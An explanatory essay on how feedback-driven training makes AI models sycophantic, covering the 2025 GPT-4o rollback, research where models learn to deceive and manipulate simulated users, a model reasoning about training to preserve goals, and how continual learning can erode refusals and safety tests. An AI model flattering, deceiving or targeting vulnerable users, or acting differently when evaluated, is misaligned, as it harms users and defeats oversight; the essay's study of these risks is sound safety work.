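An assistant can become more sycophantic even if its policy and reward model are both frozen. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama, 3,298 messages designed to tempt them into endorsing a false or distorted claim. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

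A profile of someone else made little difference, so the effect doesn't come simply from describing a person. The profile also had less effect when it was further from the message. With a long technical conversation between them, agreement was only 2.4 points above the level without personalization. Without any profile, a long personal conversation raised agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when it came from a different person, while a technical one lowered it by 1.5 points.

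The users were synthetic and the messages unusually manipulative, so the figures don't estimate how often real assistants do this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that assistants should summarize profiles differently, or leave them out, when a question calls for factual correction.

Personalization could also affect training. In the user-based version of RLHI, the reward model uses the user's profile to score answers. If a profile makes a reward model favor agreement, as it does with these 14 models, the policy would learn from a larger score gap between agreeing and disagreeing answers. Users' approval of the policy's answers could then carry the bias into the next round of data. The Meta study tested only the models' answers, so the size of this effect on reward models is unknown.

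## What happened when ChatGPT was trained on thumbs-up data?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI believes contributed to the problem along with other changes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

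The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night, to quickly reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What went into the update

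OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, its engineers tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them in a single model. They then trained that model by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that reflected whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec, and liked by users.

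The April update changed memory, the freshness of the data and the use of user feedback, among other things. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks became an additional reward signal, which was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes that they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The company's account doesn't include an experiment that removes one change at a time, so we can't tell from it how much of the problem came from the clicks.

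It is also unclear how new the use of clicks was. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the signals the company generally uses to teach its models, and blamed the update's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Clicks may therefore have influenced earlier versions in some other way before they became a separate reward.

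### How a new signal weakens an old one

OpenAI hasn't published its weights, but a made-up example shows how this kind of dilution works. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above an answer that agrees with the user's mistake, while the user signal scores agreement 0.6 above correction. If the user signal has a share w of the weighted average, agreement's advantage is

0.6w − 1 × (1 − w) = 1.6w − 1.

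Agreement earns the higher reward once w passes 62.5%, but sycophancy increases at much lower values of w. The table applies the formula for the ideal policy to a reference model that agrees with the mistake 30% of the time, with λ = 0.2.

| User signal's share | Agreement's score advantage | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | 0.3% |
| 30% | −0.52 | 3% |
| 50% | −0.20 | 14% |
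| 62.5% | 0 | 30% |
| 80% | +0.28 | 63% |

When the user signal makes up 50% of the combined reward, the reward still favors correcting the mistake, but the model agrees with the mistake far more often than it would without the user signal. A developer who checked only which answer the reward ranks first would see no difference.

Two changes can also be harmless separately but harmful together. With a user share of 60%, correction leads by 0.04. If a change in the training data also reduces correction's lead in the primary signal from 1 to 0.8, agreement leads by 0.04. Without the user signal, correction would still win easily after that change. Testing each change separately, as OpenAI did, would miss the combined effect.

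A signal's strength depends on its scale as well as its weight. If the user signal's scores were ten times as far apart, agreement would win once that signal's share of the weight passed about 14%.

### Why the checks didn't stop it

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered math, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users cause harm.

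The A/B test had a more basic weakness. It measured clicks, choices between two answers, and usage, so its results partly reflected the same kind of approval the new model had just been trained to get. A model that had learned to flatter would be expected to do well, and the small group of users who tried it did seem to like it. Unlike Suhr and Artzi's card game, the test had no separate check that could expose the flattery.

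Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone, and it launched the update because users had responded positively. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe that decision in more detail in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had created many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager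 to validate users and keep conversations going. OpenAI gave the performance metrics more weight than the team's objection.

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed it outside the formal review. In that case, the company had a more specific warning than the phrase "slightly off" suggests.

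According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the version they restored, a late-March release called GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the last couple of updates had been "too sycophant-y". The company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI released GG before it added the new reward in April, so that reward can't explain GG's sycophancy. Either earlier training had already favored agreement or other changes also contributed.

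The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospitalizations and three deaths. The April update was live for only a few days, and OpenAI's leaders had begun receiving worrying messages from users in March. These cases are therefore better evidence of how ChatGPT behaved over several months than of the effect of one reward signal.

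### Choosing versions by A/B test

A company can push its product toward flattery even if it never trains on user feedback. Suppose it repeatedly A/B tests several versions of a model and releases the one that brings the most people back. Even if the reward model stays frozen, each round favors any trait that increases return visits, whether or not anyone intended to select it.

A version of the model can keep users by being helpful, but helpfulness is hard to improve. It can also keep them by agreeing with them, ending every answer with another question, hiding its uncertainty or encouraging emotional attachment.

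For example, suppose that helpfulness and flattery vary independently and normally across five versions, and that both traits increase return visits equally. The version with the most return visits will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in both helpfulness and flattery. If the next five versions start from that one and vary just as much, a second round adds about another 0.8 to each trait.

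The main objection is that this kind of selection is weak. A decision to release or reject one version provides at most one bit of information, and a choice among five provides about 2.3 bits. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, adjusts a model using scores for huge numbers of responses. Selection also can't favor a trait that is the same in every version. With only a few releases a year, A/B tests alone probably wouldn't turn a balanced model into an extremely sycophantic one.

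In April 2025, however, training and selection both encouraged flattery. The click-based reward made it more likely, and the A/B test then favored a flattering version. Training and selection combined in a similar way for Meta's character chatbots. Testers who can recognize flattery would interrupt this process, but only if those testers can veto a version that users like.

### A single update, not a standing loop

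The GPT-4o update was periodic, although some people cite it as a warning against continual updating. Updating in rounds allowed time for human review but didn't prevent the failure. It did leave OpenAI with an earlier version to restore, though that version had some of the same fault.

The case offers no direct evidence of what a continually running loop would have done. Feedback from annoyed users might have corrected the model within hours. But the A/B testers had liked the model, so clicks from a broader group might have reinforced the flattery while a vocal minority complained. The system prompt fix came about three days after the rollout began. A loop as fast as Cursor's five-hour one would have produced about 14 versions in that time, and engineers would have had to work out which was safe to restore.

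OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later described a router in ChatGPT that is continuously trained on live signals, including how often users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct. The router decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. It doesn't write answers, so it can't learn to flatter anyone directly. But if users liked one model because it was more agreeable, training on their preferences could send more questions to that model.

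### What OpenAI changed afterward

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release, and explain even subtle updates and their known limitations. In an earlier statement, it had promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

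The clearest result came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, a method broadly similar to the penalty Shapira and colleagues proposed. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paid users. OpenAI also noted that changes to the system prompt have less effect than further training.

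The measurements on real traffic are more convincing than the fixed test, but the system card doesn't give the underlying rates for the A/B tests, so a 69% reduction could mean a fall from 30% to about 9%, or from 3% to about 1%.

OpenAI then added test sets for mental health and for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, in an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card. But the commercial pressure continued. That same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

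A later release shows that conflicting test results are still hard to weigh. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August update to ChatGPT's default models, reports results from long, deliberately difficult simulated conversations. In the self-harm test, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% with the June version of the previous model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Online experiments had found no increase in undesirable responses, so OpenAI launched the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. These experiments were better evidence than the A/B tests of April 2025 because they checked for harmful responses as well as approval. But serious cases are rare, so an online experiment could miss a real increase.

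The card also gives a much fuller explanation of an update than GPT-4o's users received, and it lists scores for the May and June versions. It scores emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. The safety and alignment results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cover emotional reliance and deception but include no separate sycophancy score. OpenAI now requires alignment tests before its staff can use Astra models widely as coding agents. A model that fails can be blocked, but the published tests mainly check whether models evade restrictions or mislead users about completed work.

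### How common is sycophancy now?

The best public figures for a deployed assistant come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026, kept only those from unique users, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader judged whether Claude was willing to push back, hold its position, keep praise in proportion and speak frankly.

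Claude behaved sycophantically in 9% of these conversations, but the rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Anthropic suggests that Claude is more sycophantic about relationships partly because users push back more. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user challenged it and 9% of those where the user didn't, and users challenged it in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% of those about other subjects. But if Claude's rates with and without pushback were the same for every subject, the extra challenges would raise sycophancy about relationships by only about half a percentage point. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as the one-sided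 accounts that Anthropic also mentions.

These rates cover only one company's users and only conversations about personal decisions, so they don't apply to AI assistants in general. The grader was itself a Claude model, though staff checked a small subset of its judgments. The rates can't be compared with OpenAI's scores, which come from different prompts and a different grader.

Anthropic used the findings to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It created artificial conversations about relationships with the kinds of pushback that had led Claude to give in, had the model write two responses to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against Anthropic's written principles. It then tested the new models on real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, which people had shared through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The new models had to continue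 these conversations from partway through, as if they had written the earlier replies themselves.

In this test, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic cautions that many things change between model generations, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. The clicks in this test helped find conversations worth examining, and the grader could mark a response as sycophantic even if the user had given it a thumbs-up.

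## Can a system learn to change the people who rate it?

In simulations, a policy trained on approval can learn to influence the people who give it, but there is much less evidence from real users. A policy can raise its score by serving people's existing preferences better, or by changing the people so that they approve of what they get. A cooking assistant might earn more thumbs-ups because its recipes improved, or because its users developed a taste for the salty food it kept suggesting. Sycophancy doesn't require changing people, because it works on those who already like agreement.

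A batch of ratings can't show whether an assistant's answers improved or its users' tastes changed. Suppose the share of users who choose a salty recipe over a milder one rises from 60% to 75%. A reward model retrained on the new choices will widen the score gap between the two from about 0.4 to 1.1 in either case, because each choice records only which recipe the user chose. Having people judge the old recipes again would reveal a change in taste, but not whether the assistant or a food trend caused it. To measure the assistant's influence, the developer needs a comparison group of similar people who used a different version or none at all.

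### Learning to exploit simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when some users reward harmful behavior. They started with a safety-trained Llama 3 8B and used other language models to simulate the users. In each round, the simulated users talked with the model and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, without a separate reward model. The updated model had the conversations in the next round.

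The researchers built four settings with about 128,000 starting conversations:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Any reply that didn't mention the booking tool's error, which users couldn't see | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of it |
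| Advice on a risky choice | Users who took the risk had a good experience and rated later replies higher | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

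In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful support. Even when only 2% did so, the policy learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without the hint. Such a narrow problem is easy to miss, since a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

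The team tried two safeguards:

- **More safety training.** They mixed standard safety examples into every round. In the therapy setting this barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on public tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
- **Filtering by a judge.** GPT-4o mini removed conversations it considered harmful before the policy could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations, and the policy learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

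The judge could detect most of the harmful behavior in the therapy and political settings, but the policy still became consistently harmful there by learning from the borderline conversations the judge had let through. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity were even less useful as warnings. Their scores often barely changed when every user rewarded harm, and in the 2% case they matched the original model's.

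These are simulations with small models from 2024, in settings the researchers chose because they expected problems. In most of them, the policy exploits the raters without changing them. The simulated users in the therapy and political settings had fixed tastes, and in the booking setting the policy hid a fact from users. Only the advice setting rewarded the policy for changing what a user did next, and Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic because the harmful choice led to a good experience. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a feedback loop can find vulnerable users than that it can make users vulnerable.

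The policies in these experiments didn't need to reason about training, because trial and error was enough. But in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that a recent model occasionally reasons about training unprompted, apparently to protect goals it believes its developers intended. In a standing loop, any conversation may become training data, so a model that reasons this way could choose answers partly for their effect on later versions, and could preserve bad goals as well as good ones.

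### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such cases. The theory applies to reward models because they predict approval, and those predictions determine what people see.

Their main example is a biased coin, but the same numbers work for a news site that promotes a type of story more when it expects readers to like it. Suppose actual approval is

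0.7 + 0.25 × (predicted approval − 0.5).

A prediction of 50% leaves approval at 70%, and each point the prediction rises above 50% adds a quarter of a point to approval. If the site first predicts 70%, approval rises to 75%. After retraining, it predicts 75%, approval rises to 76.25%, and the process settles at about 76.7%. The model is then performatively stable, the property that Wolf and colleagues discussed for iterated RLHF. Its predictions are exactly right, but nearly 7 points of the approval result from the predictions.

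Predicting 90% would give the site a smaller error than the stable prediction does. Actual approval would be 80%, and the average squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170. The prediction would be 10 points too high, but readers who approve 80% of the time are easier to predict than readers who approve 77% of the time. A system can therefore reduce its error by making people more predictable. Ordinary retraining doesn't account for this effect because it takes the latest data as given, but a system that optimized its own error over many rounds would learn to use it.

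Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data change only mildly in response to the model and the loss function is smooth and curves upward strongly enough. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extended the theory to strong influence. In the simplest case, each round of retraining gives

next score = (S + β × current score) / (1 + δ),

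where S is the part of people's ratings that doesn't depend on the model, β is the strength of the model's influence, and δ is a penalty on large scores. Scores converge if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a developer can control even a strong influence with a large enough penalty.

A developer with several rounds of ratings can also use this model to measure the system's influence. Suppose S = 4, β = 0.5 and δ = 0, and the first score is 6. The next scores are 7 and 7.5, and later scores approach 8. The second increase is half the first, so the developer can infer that β is 0.5 and calculate that S is 7 − 0.5 × 6 = 4. Half of the final score of 8 therefore comes from the system's influence.

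The method fails if anything else changes between rounds. If S rises to 4.5 before the second update, the scores become 6, 7 and 8. The two increases are equal, so the developer would conclude that β is 1 and S is only 1. In a live product, where the policy, the users and the world all change at once, a comparison group is a safer way to measure influence.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good ranking, because influence can be stronger for some answers than others. If S is 4 and β is 0.5 for one answer, while S is 6 and β is 0 for another, their scores settle at 8 and 6. The answer that people would like less without the system's influence ranks higher. S doesn't necessarily measure quality either, since it includes any taste for flattery that people had from the start.

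### Whose preferences should count?

Even a developer who could measure the influence perfectly would have to decide which preferences the system should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, added this question to the mathematics of reinforcement learning. In an ordinary decision problem, one reward function R scores every action. In theirs, the reward function is R_θ, where θ stands for everything about a person that affects their judgment, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the state of the world and θ.

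Their example is Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially gives the conspiracy content a reward of −100. Seeing it once turns him into a believer, who gives it +100. To keep the sums simple, let doing nothing always earn 0. Over three steps, the totals depend on which Bob does the judging:

| Preferences used | Reward at each step | Show it all three times | Do nothing | Better choice |
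|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | R with Bob's first θ | −300 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Current | R with Bob's θ at that step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 | Show it |
| Final | R with Bob's last θ | +300 | 0 | Show it |

Freezing the reward model means optimizing for the preferences people had when they gave their labels. This protects Bob if he starts out as a skeptic. If he is already a believer, the highest-scoring policy keeps showing him conspiracy theories and steers him back if he begins to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Periodic updating may not fix it, because a person whose views the system has reinforced may ask for more of the same. In practice, a frozen reward model usually reflects the labelers' initial preferences rather than Bob's, so freezing it may preserve preferences he never had.

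Freezing doesn't remove the incentive to change people either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, although he would hate being one. A policy that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

Continual updating comes closer to using current preferences, especially if training adds up ratings over a long period. Later ratings then outweigh the first rating of −100. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If training counts rewards far enough into the future, and a change in a person allows a higher average reward than any policy could earn without it, every optimal policy will cause that change.

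Most current loops optimize over a shorter horizon. A policy trained only on the immediate rating isn't rewarded for taking −100 now to get +100 later, and the methods that Gauthier and colleagues analyzed ignore the policy's effect on the next reward model. But an A/B test that counts return visits over several weeks can favor a version that has changed its users. A short horizon can also encourage harmful influence. Clickbait gets clicks today but reduces trust later, so only a system trained on longer-term outcomes has an incentive to avoid it.

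Final preferences give the system the most freedom, because the person's earlier objections don't count. Carroll and colleagues see this as similar to standard RLHF, in which people judge a response after reading it, so the response can persuade them before they rate it. With final preferences, the system benefits from showing Bob the content even if there is only one step.

It may sometimes be acceptable for a system to change people. If the assistant showed Bob exercise videos instead, the numbers could be identical, but many people would welcome the result. Someone has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate, because that can't be determined from the mathematics.

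Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, and each either allowed harmful influence or was too cautious to be practical. The most cautious one required that every version of a person the system could bring about be at least as well off, by that version's own standards, as they would be without the system. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this requirement. The examples are deliberately simple, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would.

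In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) favor an optional mode in which assistants would optimize for long-term well-being, using signals such as less regret and steady progress toward the user's goals. Users could choose how much the assistant should challenge them and could overrule it. Such signals would penalize advice that feels good at first but causes trouble later. However, they arrive late and are hard to trace to particular answers. Regret also depends on the user's later judgment, and Bob the believer, for example, might feel none.

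### How large is the influence on real users?

The best field evidence suggests that an assistant changes people's opinions only slightly when it tries to persuade them without their noticing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited registered voters in three US states to use a chatbot built for the study. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

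| Treatment | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point figure has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it is compatible with no effect. The shift of 0.034 standard deviations comes from a more precise three-question scale and was barely statistically significant.

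Covert persuasion was weak partly because it was rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added a news story and conversation starters about the economy to create more openings. Rarity doesn't fully explain the weak result, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose earlier conversations offered more openings weren't persuaded any more than others.

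The timing of the surveys also favored the open conversation, because people answered immediately after it, while many had seen the covert arguments weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the covert arguments within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, still less than a third of the open effect. This comparison is less reliable because the groups weren't random.

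A training loop might change people more than this chatbot did. Velez and colleagues used fixed instructions on a single subject, whereas a loop can try many approaches and keep whatever raises its ratings. It can also work on subjects that users bring up themselves, such as the personal conflicts in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, where one conversation made people feel more in the right. And it needs to change only what people reward in an answer, which the field experiment didn't measure and which may be easier or harder to change than their views on economic policy.

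On the other hand, user feedback may discourage persuasion that people notice. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. When Velez and colleagues used a public reward model to score covert and openly persuasive replies to the same messages, the covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on approval would therefore tend to favor covert persuasion, which was much less effective than open persuasion in this experiment.

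## Can safety tests keep up with a reward that keeps changing?

Safety tests can keep up if the developer waits for the results before releasing each new version. A system that learns from users and updates every few hours leaves time for a short automated check, but not for a full evaluation. Developers can add other safeguards, such as limits on how much the system may differ from a tested version, but each misses some kinds of change.

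The strongest argument for freezing is that a test result describes the version tested. If evaluators test a model in January and users get the same weights until June, the January result still applies in June, except where the model's memory, its tools or users' requests have changed. If the weights change every day, the result is evidence about June's model only to the extent that the two versions behave alike.

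Even when the reward model is frozen, the policy can keep training against it, so earlier safety tests of the policy can go out of date. Freezing does give the developer a known training target. An engineer can check once whether the reward model scores a refusal above working malware, and the result for those test cases will hold in every later training run. If the reward model changes too, the developer has to check both how the policy behaves now and what its next round of training will encourage.

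### How honest users can wear down refusals

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and explains why. After release, its weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its work. Some users object to a refusal, for example by saying they are security professionals who need the code to test a client's defenses. Most are telling the truth, so complying usually satisfies them, and the updates reinforce it. Over thousands of conversations CodeBot refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it.

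User satisfaction is a poor measure here because the people who would be harmed don't give feedback. Suppose 98% of the users who object are honest and each gains 1 unit of value from the code, while the other 2% are attackers who each do 100 units of damage to someone else. The average value of giving in is 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so CodeBot should keep refusing or ask for proof. But the attackers are as pleased with the code as everyone else, so all the feedback is positive, and collecting more of it won't reveal the damage. People can also deliberately give a learning system misleading feedback to steer it toward harmful behavior.

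CodeBot could change in other ways that make its tests misleading. It might learn how to exploit software flaws from researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might also learn to recognize evaluators' formal, systematic questions and answer them more cautiously, so that even a new test would give a false picture. Testing more often could make this worse if the system also learns from the tests. This thought experiment describes a mechanism but doesn't show how fast it would work.

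### Safety training no longer comes last

Developers usually train a model on text, then on tasks and safe behavior, and then freeze it, so no later training can overwrite the safety training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning ends it, because the model then keeps training on whatever happens in use.

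Developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behavior, but they have much less control over what happens in deployment. The essay compares learning in deployment to people learning on the job, where someone who bills by the hour may become less honest about their time. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data also becomes less useful, since the model can learn it later. A malicious user could supply the material one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a complete dataset submitted for fine-tuning.

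How serious this is depends on two properties of the updates. Bounded updates can take the system only so far from the version that evaluators tested. Readable updates let people see what it has learned. Both are matters of degree, and they can occur in any combination:

| Updates | Example | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, readable | A notes file with a size limit | Read the notes and delete bad ones |
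| Unbounded, readable | A library of written skills that keeps growing | Read individual entries, though perhaps not all of them |
| Bounded, opaque | Weight updates held close to a tested version | Limit the size of the change without knowing its content |
| Unbounded, opaque | Weight updates with a moving reference model | Test the behavior again |

People can read the changes to a rewritten scoring rubric, but the changes from retraining a reward model's parameters are mostly opaque. The essay's authors hope that companies won't release systems with unbounded, opaque updates to the public. They think companies may instead keep these continually learning systems internal and release snapshots as often as they can test them thoroughly. They also expect open-source developers to release unbounded systems eventually, which could pressure companies to do the same.

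### Small steps that add up

A release gate is a set of tests that a new version must pass before users get it. Cursor fits one into its five-hour cycle. These tests usually check whether the new version is noticeably worse than the current one, so small losses can add up over many updates without any version failing.

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and each release loses 0.5% of the current rate. The first release brings it down to 94.5%, which few developers would notice. After 50 releases the rate is

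95% × 0.995^50 ≈ 74%.

At one release every five hours, 50 releases take less than 11 days. A gate that allows a drop of 2 percentage points from the previous version would pass all 50, because each drop is less than half a point. If the gate instead compares each version with the original 95%, the fifth release fails at 92.6%.

This calculation assumes perfect measurement. If testers give each version a separate sample of 1,000 harmful requests, the measured difference between two versions has a standard deviation of about 1 point from chance alone, twice the size of the real drop. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline helps here too, because the total loss keeps growing while the noise stays about the same.

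Medical statisticians call this problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last, the tenth may be much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. Their approval tests accepted a new version if it improved either sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and lowered the other by at most 5 points.

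In one simulation, each version the manufacturer proposed lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the two measures swapping each time. In another, the versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. The final accuracy, shown in the table, was nearly the same on both measures.

| Gate compares each new version with | Steady decline (starts at 79%) | Improvement, then ups and downs (starts at 70%) |
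|---|---|---|
| The latest approved version | 72% | 80% |
| The first version | 78% | 75% |
| Every approved version | 78% | 80% |

Comparing each candidate with the first version stopped the steady decline but allowed later improvements to be lost, because a candidate much worse than an improved version could still beat a weak first version. Comparing each candidate with every approved version prevented both problems.

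The strictest gate also made its statistical tests harder to pass as it ran more of them. Any test sometimes passes a bad version by chance. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 will pass.

Strict gates also delay good updates. When Feng and colleagues simulated software that improved as its data accumulated, average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5% with the strict gate and 92.2% with no gate. When conditions kept changing which version was better, average accuracy with the strict gate was about 69%, slightly below the 71% from never updating. A developer whose users' preferences are changing could have the same problem, since old test results are less predictive of how the next version will perform. The researchers suggest a thorough human review every couple of years, with automated gates in between.

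Safety tests can't catch changes they don't measure, as OpenAI found when none of its required tests covered GPT-4o's sycophancy. Some changes are also hard to anticipate. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) mentions a model that began talking about goblins more often after training rewarded it for a "nerdy" personality.

### Limits on distance

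The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested version, and evaluating it again if it drifts too far. KL divergence is an obvious way to measure that distance, but averaging it over all conversations can hide a dangerous change in a few.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a request the model should refuse, and the refusal rate for these requests falls from 95% to 74%. The KL divergence between the old and new refusal rates is about 0.24 on those requests, but this adds only 0.000024 to the average over all conversations. A harmless change of tone could easily add thousands of times as much, so developers need to measure drift separately on dangerous requests.

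A limit on KL divergence strict enough to guarantee safe behavior would also prevent most learning. Under Pinsker's inequality, guaranteeing that the refusal rate for a given request changes by no more than 1 percentage point requires a divergence of at most 0.0002. Choosing the best of 16 answers produces a divergence of about 1.8. Looser limits can still be useful for triggering new tests, but they don't guarantee the results.

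Another approach is to measure changes inside the network. If researchers knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse, they could check those features after every update and perhaps catch a change before it showed up in the model's behavior. The initiative acknowledges that current tools mostly describe a fixed model and that no one has mature methods for tracking such features through training.

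### Logs and rollback

Logs of what a system learned from, and when, could help investigators determine whether a harmful behavior came from the original training, later use or both. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes a developer that builds a model that doesn't discriminate by race, a second company that adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent who unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through everyday use. The agent caused the change but knows the least about how to prevent it. A log could show when the discrimination began, but a court would still have to decide who was responsible.

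A log of training data is also much less informative than a readable update, because a list of the conversations Cursor uses in each cycle wouldn't show what the model learned from them.

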